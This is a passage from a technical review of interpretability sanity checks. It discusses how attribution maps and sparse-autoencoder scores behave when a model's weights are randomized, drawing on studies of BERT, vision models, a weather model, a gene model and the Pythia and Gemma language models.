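The theorem suggests the opposite for Attention Rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores everything else in the network. These matrices have no negative entries and each row adds up to 1, so the rows of a long product tend to become alike, as the columns did in the four-layer z+ example. Randomizing the upper attention layers should therefore have little effect. The method doesn't use the classification layer's weights, so randomizing them can't change the result.

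You and colleagues compared these methods with leave-one-out, which removes one token and records the change in the logit. They used BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on two sets of film reviews. The table gives the average correlation between each method's scores and the leave-one-out scores:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
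| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error, although the difference on IMDB is tiny. The comparison doesn't measure sensitivity to the upper layers. Integrated Gradients responds to those layers in image classifiers, yet here it had almost no correlation with leave-one-out.

They also found that AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication. For the product $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$, splitting relevance equally at each step gives $(6, 6, 12)$ if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and $(12, 6, 6)$ if it starts with the last two. In two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, the AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Since a map can change when the function hasn't, a change after randomization doesn't prove that a method's maps reflect what the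 network computes.

### Image, weather and gene models

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, re-initialized ten randomly chosen layers in networks of different sizes. They measured the change in each map as 1 minus the absolute correlation with the original, using photographs of cats and dogs:

| Network | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
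|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.593 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.904 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.693 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.571 |

Pretraining made much more difference than size. Cedro and Chlebus take this as a sign that the maps of pretrained networks depend more on learned weights. But noisier maps would also have lower correlations, and the experiment didn't compare two random networks, which would have shown how alike unrelated maps are. For Grad-CAM, we can estimate that two unrelated 7 by 7 maps have an average absolute correlation of about 0.12, so we should expect a change of at most about 0.88, which the pretrained ResNet-50 reached.

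The pretrained networks' maps weren't consistently better at marking the right region. In 60 comparisons of localization scores, pretrained networks did better in 15, networks trained from scratch did as well or better in another 15, and the other 30 showed no significant difference. The study included no modified backpropagation method, so it can't show whether larger networks make upper-layer invariance worse.

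In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) include the missing comparison in a study of a weather model. The model is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points on a map of the Earth. They randomized all its weights with five different seeds, then compared the random models' attribution maps with the trained model's and with one another. For Integrated Gradients, the random models' maps were more similar to one another than to the trained model's. Gradient times input gave similar results.

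The agreement among random models shows how much of a map comes from the input and the architecture alone. In this network, each forecast depends mostly on nearby points, and a direct connection copies the variable's value from six hours earlier to the output, so any network of this design will produce maps with something in common. Lucatelli and colleagues avoided rank correlation because most scores are almost zero and would inflate it, as the black pixels of MNIST did. They randomized all the weights together, so the result doesn't show which layers the maps depend on.

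The choice of control can also reverse a conclusion. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied LRP to a transformer that predicts how altering one gene changes the activity of others. They used simulated cells with 128 genes, so they knew which genes directly regulate which. For each altered gene, they took the six other genes that responded most and checked whether LRP gave high ranks to the direct targets among them.

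They compared the results with two kinds of untrained model, one with all its weights random and one with only the upper part untrained. After five passes through the training data, LRP found more of the direct targets in the trained model than in either untrained one. The model's own predictions didn't yet show this difference, which suggests that the attributions revealed learning before the output did.

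The result looked weaker against a different control. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues rewired the true network at random but kept each gene's number of incoming and outgoing connections. Among the six genes, LRP matched the true connections no better than it matched the rewired ones. It had picked out genes that respond strongly, without distinguishing direct targets from genes that respond for other reasons. Doing better than a random model shows that training made a difference, but not that the tool found the structure the researcher was looking for.

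### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer of a larger model. It does this using a long list of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept the larger model uses, such as legal language.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

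| Version | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized with embeddings | All weights are random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized without embeddings | The same, but the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back stay as trained |
| Step 0 | The weights are those from before training |
| Noise control | The weights are trained, but each token's input vector is fresh random noise |

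To score a latent, they gave a large language model passages in which the latent was active and had it write a description of the latent. They then showed the language model passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the AUROC of these judgements, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They scored 100 latents from each SAE.

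For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were also broadly similar for both versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

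Even a random transformer turns the same word into a similar pattern of activations each time. An SAE can therefore learn an easily described latent, such as one that is active only on the word "river". The noise control removes this regularity by giving "river" a different vector each time it occurs. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve the sparse structure of language or add to it, but they don't settle which.

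They did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each latent. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

Entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the later layers. But entropy doesn't measure abstraction directly, and the noise control had high entropy without having learned any abstract concepts.

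### Invariant outputs and uninformative scores

The SAE result differs from the failure of a heat map. Let $E(f)$ be a tool's output for a model $f$, and let $q$ be a quality score calculated from that output. If the trained and random models give the same output, their scores must match:

$$E(f_{\text{trained}}) = E(f_{\text{random}}) \;\Rightarrow\; q(E(f_{\text{trained}})) = q(E(f_{\text{random}})).$$

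Equal scores don't show that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are alike, because their latents may still be quite different. By contrast, if a z+ map stays the same after the upper layers are randomized, no score can recover the missing information about those layers from the map.

For example, one SAE might have a latent for the word "river" and another a latent for passages about flooding. Only the second concept would require the model to learn something about meaning, but both latents get a high score if their descriptions correctly predict when they are active, because the score measures how easy a latent is to describe. Heap and colleagues' entropy results show that the latents differ, so the fault they found is at least partly in the score.

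A high score on a random model isn't necessarily a mistake. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, which the SAE may describe accurately. They recommend routinely reporting scores for randomized models as a baseline and developing more direct measures of abstraction.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

The SAEs themselves could also be at fault. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by leaving the language model as trained and making part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction in the space of activations. The researchers used three baselines:

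- Frozen Decoder keeps the directions at their random starting values.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with the starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder's weights random and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They report these headline scores, with most of the experiments on the language model Gemma-2-2B:

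| Score | Fully trained SAE | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing (how well single latents identify known concepts) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (how precisely latents can change the model's behaviour) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the baselines are not completely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting value. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn a great deal. Frozen Decoder is a stricter test, but training still adjusts its encoder.

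Their experiment with artificial data tests the SAEs more directly, because the true features are known. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 features, which were random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of SAE reproduced about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which Heap and colleagues also used, found 99.9% of the features.

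When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK found only 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The reconstruction score therefore did not distinguish TopK from the three worse types.
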